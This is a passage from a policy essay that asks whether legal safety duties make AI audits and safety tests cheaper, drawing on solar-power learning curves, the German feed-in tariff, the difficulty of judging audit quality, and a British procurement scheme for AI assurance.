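Legal duties could lower the cost of safety in two ways. Developers that have to use a safeguard will look for a cheaper one, especially if the law sets the goal and not the method. Firms that sell tests and audits can also spread their fixed costs over more customers. If a firm spends $20 million on testing software and $1 million on each audit, it breaks even by charging five customers $5 million each or twenty customers $2 million each. A developer in a country with no such law can also buy the cheaper audit, just as households in Pakistan could buy cheaper panels.

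Experience may lower costs further, but there are few large AI developers to learn from. Suppose ten of them each need one audit a year. The total number of audits would grow from ten after the first year to eighty after the eighth, which is three doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost of an audit would fall by about half. At 10%, it would fall by 27%. Solar manufacturers went through far more doublings while making the same basic product, whereas auditors will have to keep learning how to examine new kinds of AI systems.

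More people wanted solar power as it got cheaper, but a developer legally required to buy one audit a year will still buy only one if the price halves. Cheaper audits would make people safer only if the government required more of them or better ones.

Quality is a bigger problem. The German tariff paid for each kilowatt-hour, which a meter could count, but no similar instrument measures the quality of an audit. A developer that wants only to comply with the law will prefer the cheapest auditor the law allows, so a falling price could mean that auditors have become more efficient or that their audits have become less thorough.

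Governments can avoid some of this by buying safety techniques themselves, which gives them a reason to care whether the product works. In its October budget, Britain set aside another £60 million for a scheme that pays companies to solve problems in health care and in AI security and assurance. (techUK puts the amount for research procurement at £80 million.) techUK welcomes the scheme as a "demand-side mechanism" and wants it to favour firms that build, employ people and invest in Britain. This would be a mild local content rule, with the usual risk of excluding the best supplier. Unlike an advance market commitment, the scheme isn't a promise to buy a particular product at a set price, so suppliers have less reason to invest before they win a contract.

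There is little evidence yet on whether any of this makes safety cheaper. The laws are new, and nobody seems to have tracked and published the prices of AI audits or safety tests over time. Anthropic's filters became much cheaper between 2025 and 2026, around the time the EU's duties took effect, but Anthropic was already running them and would have saved money on them with or without the law.
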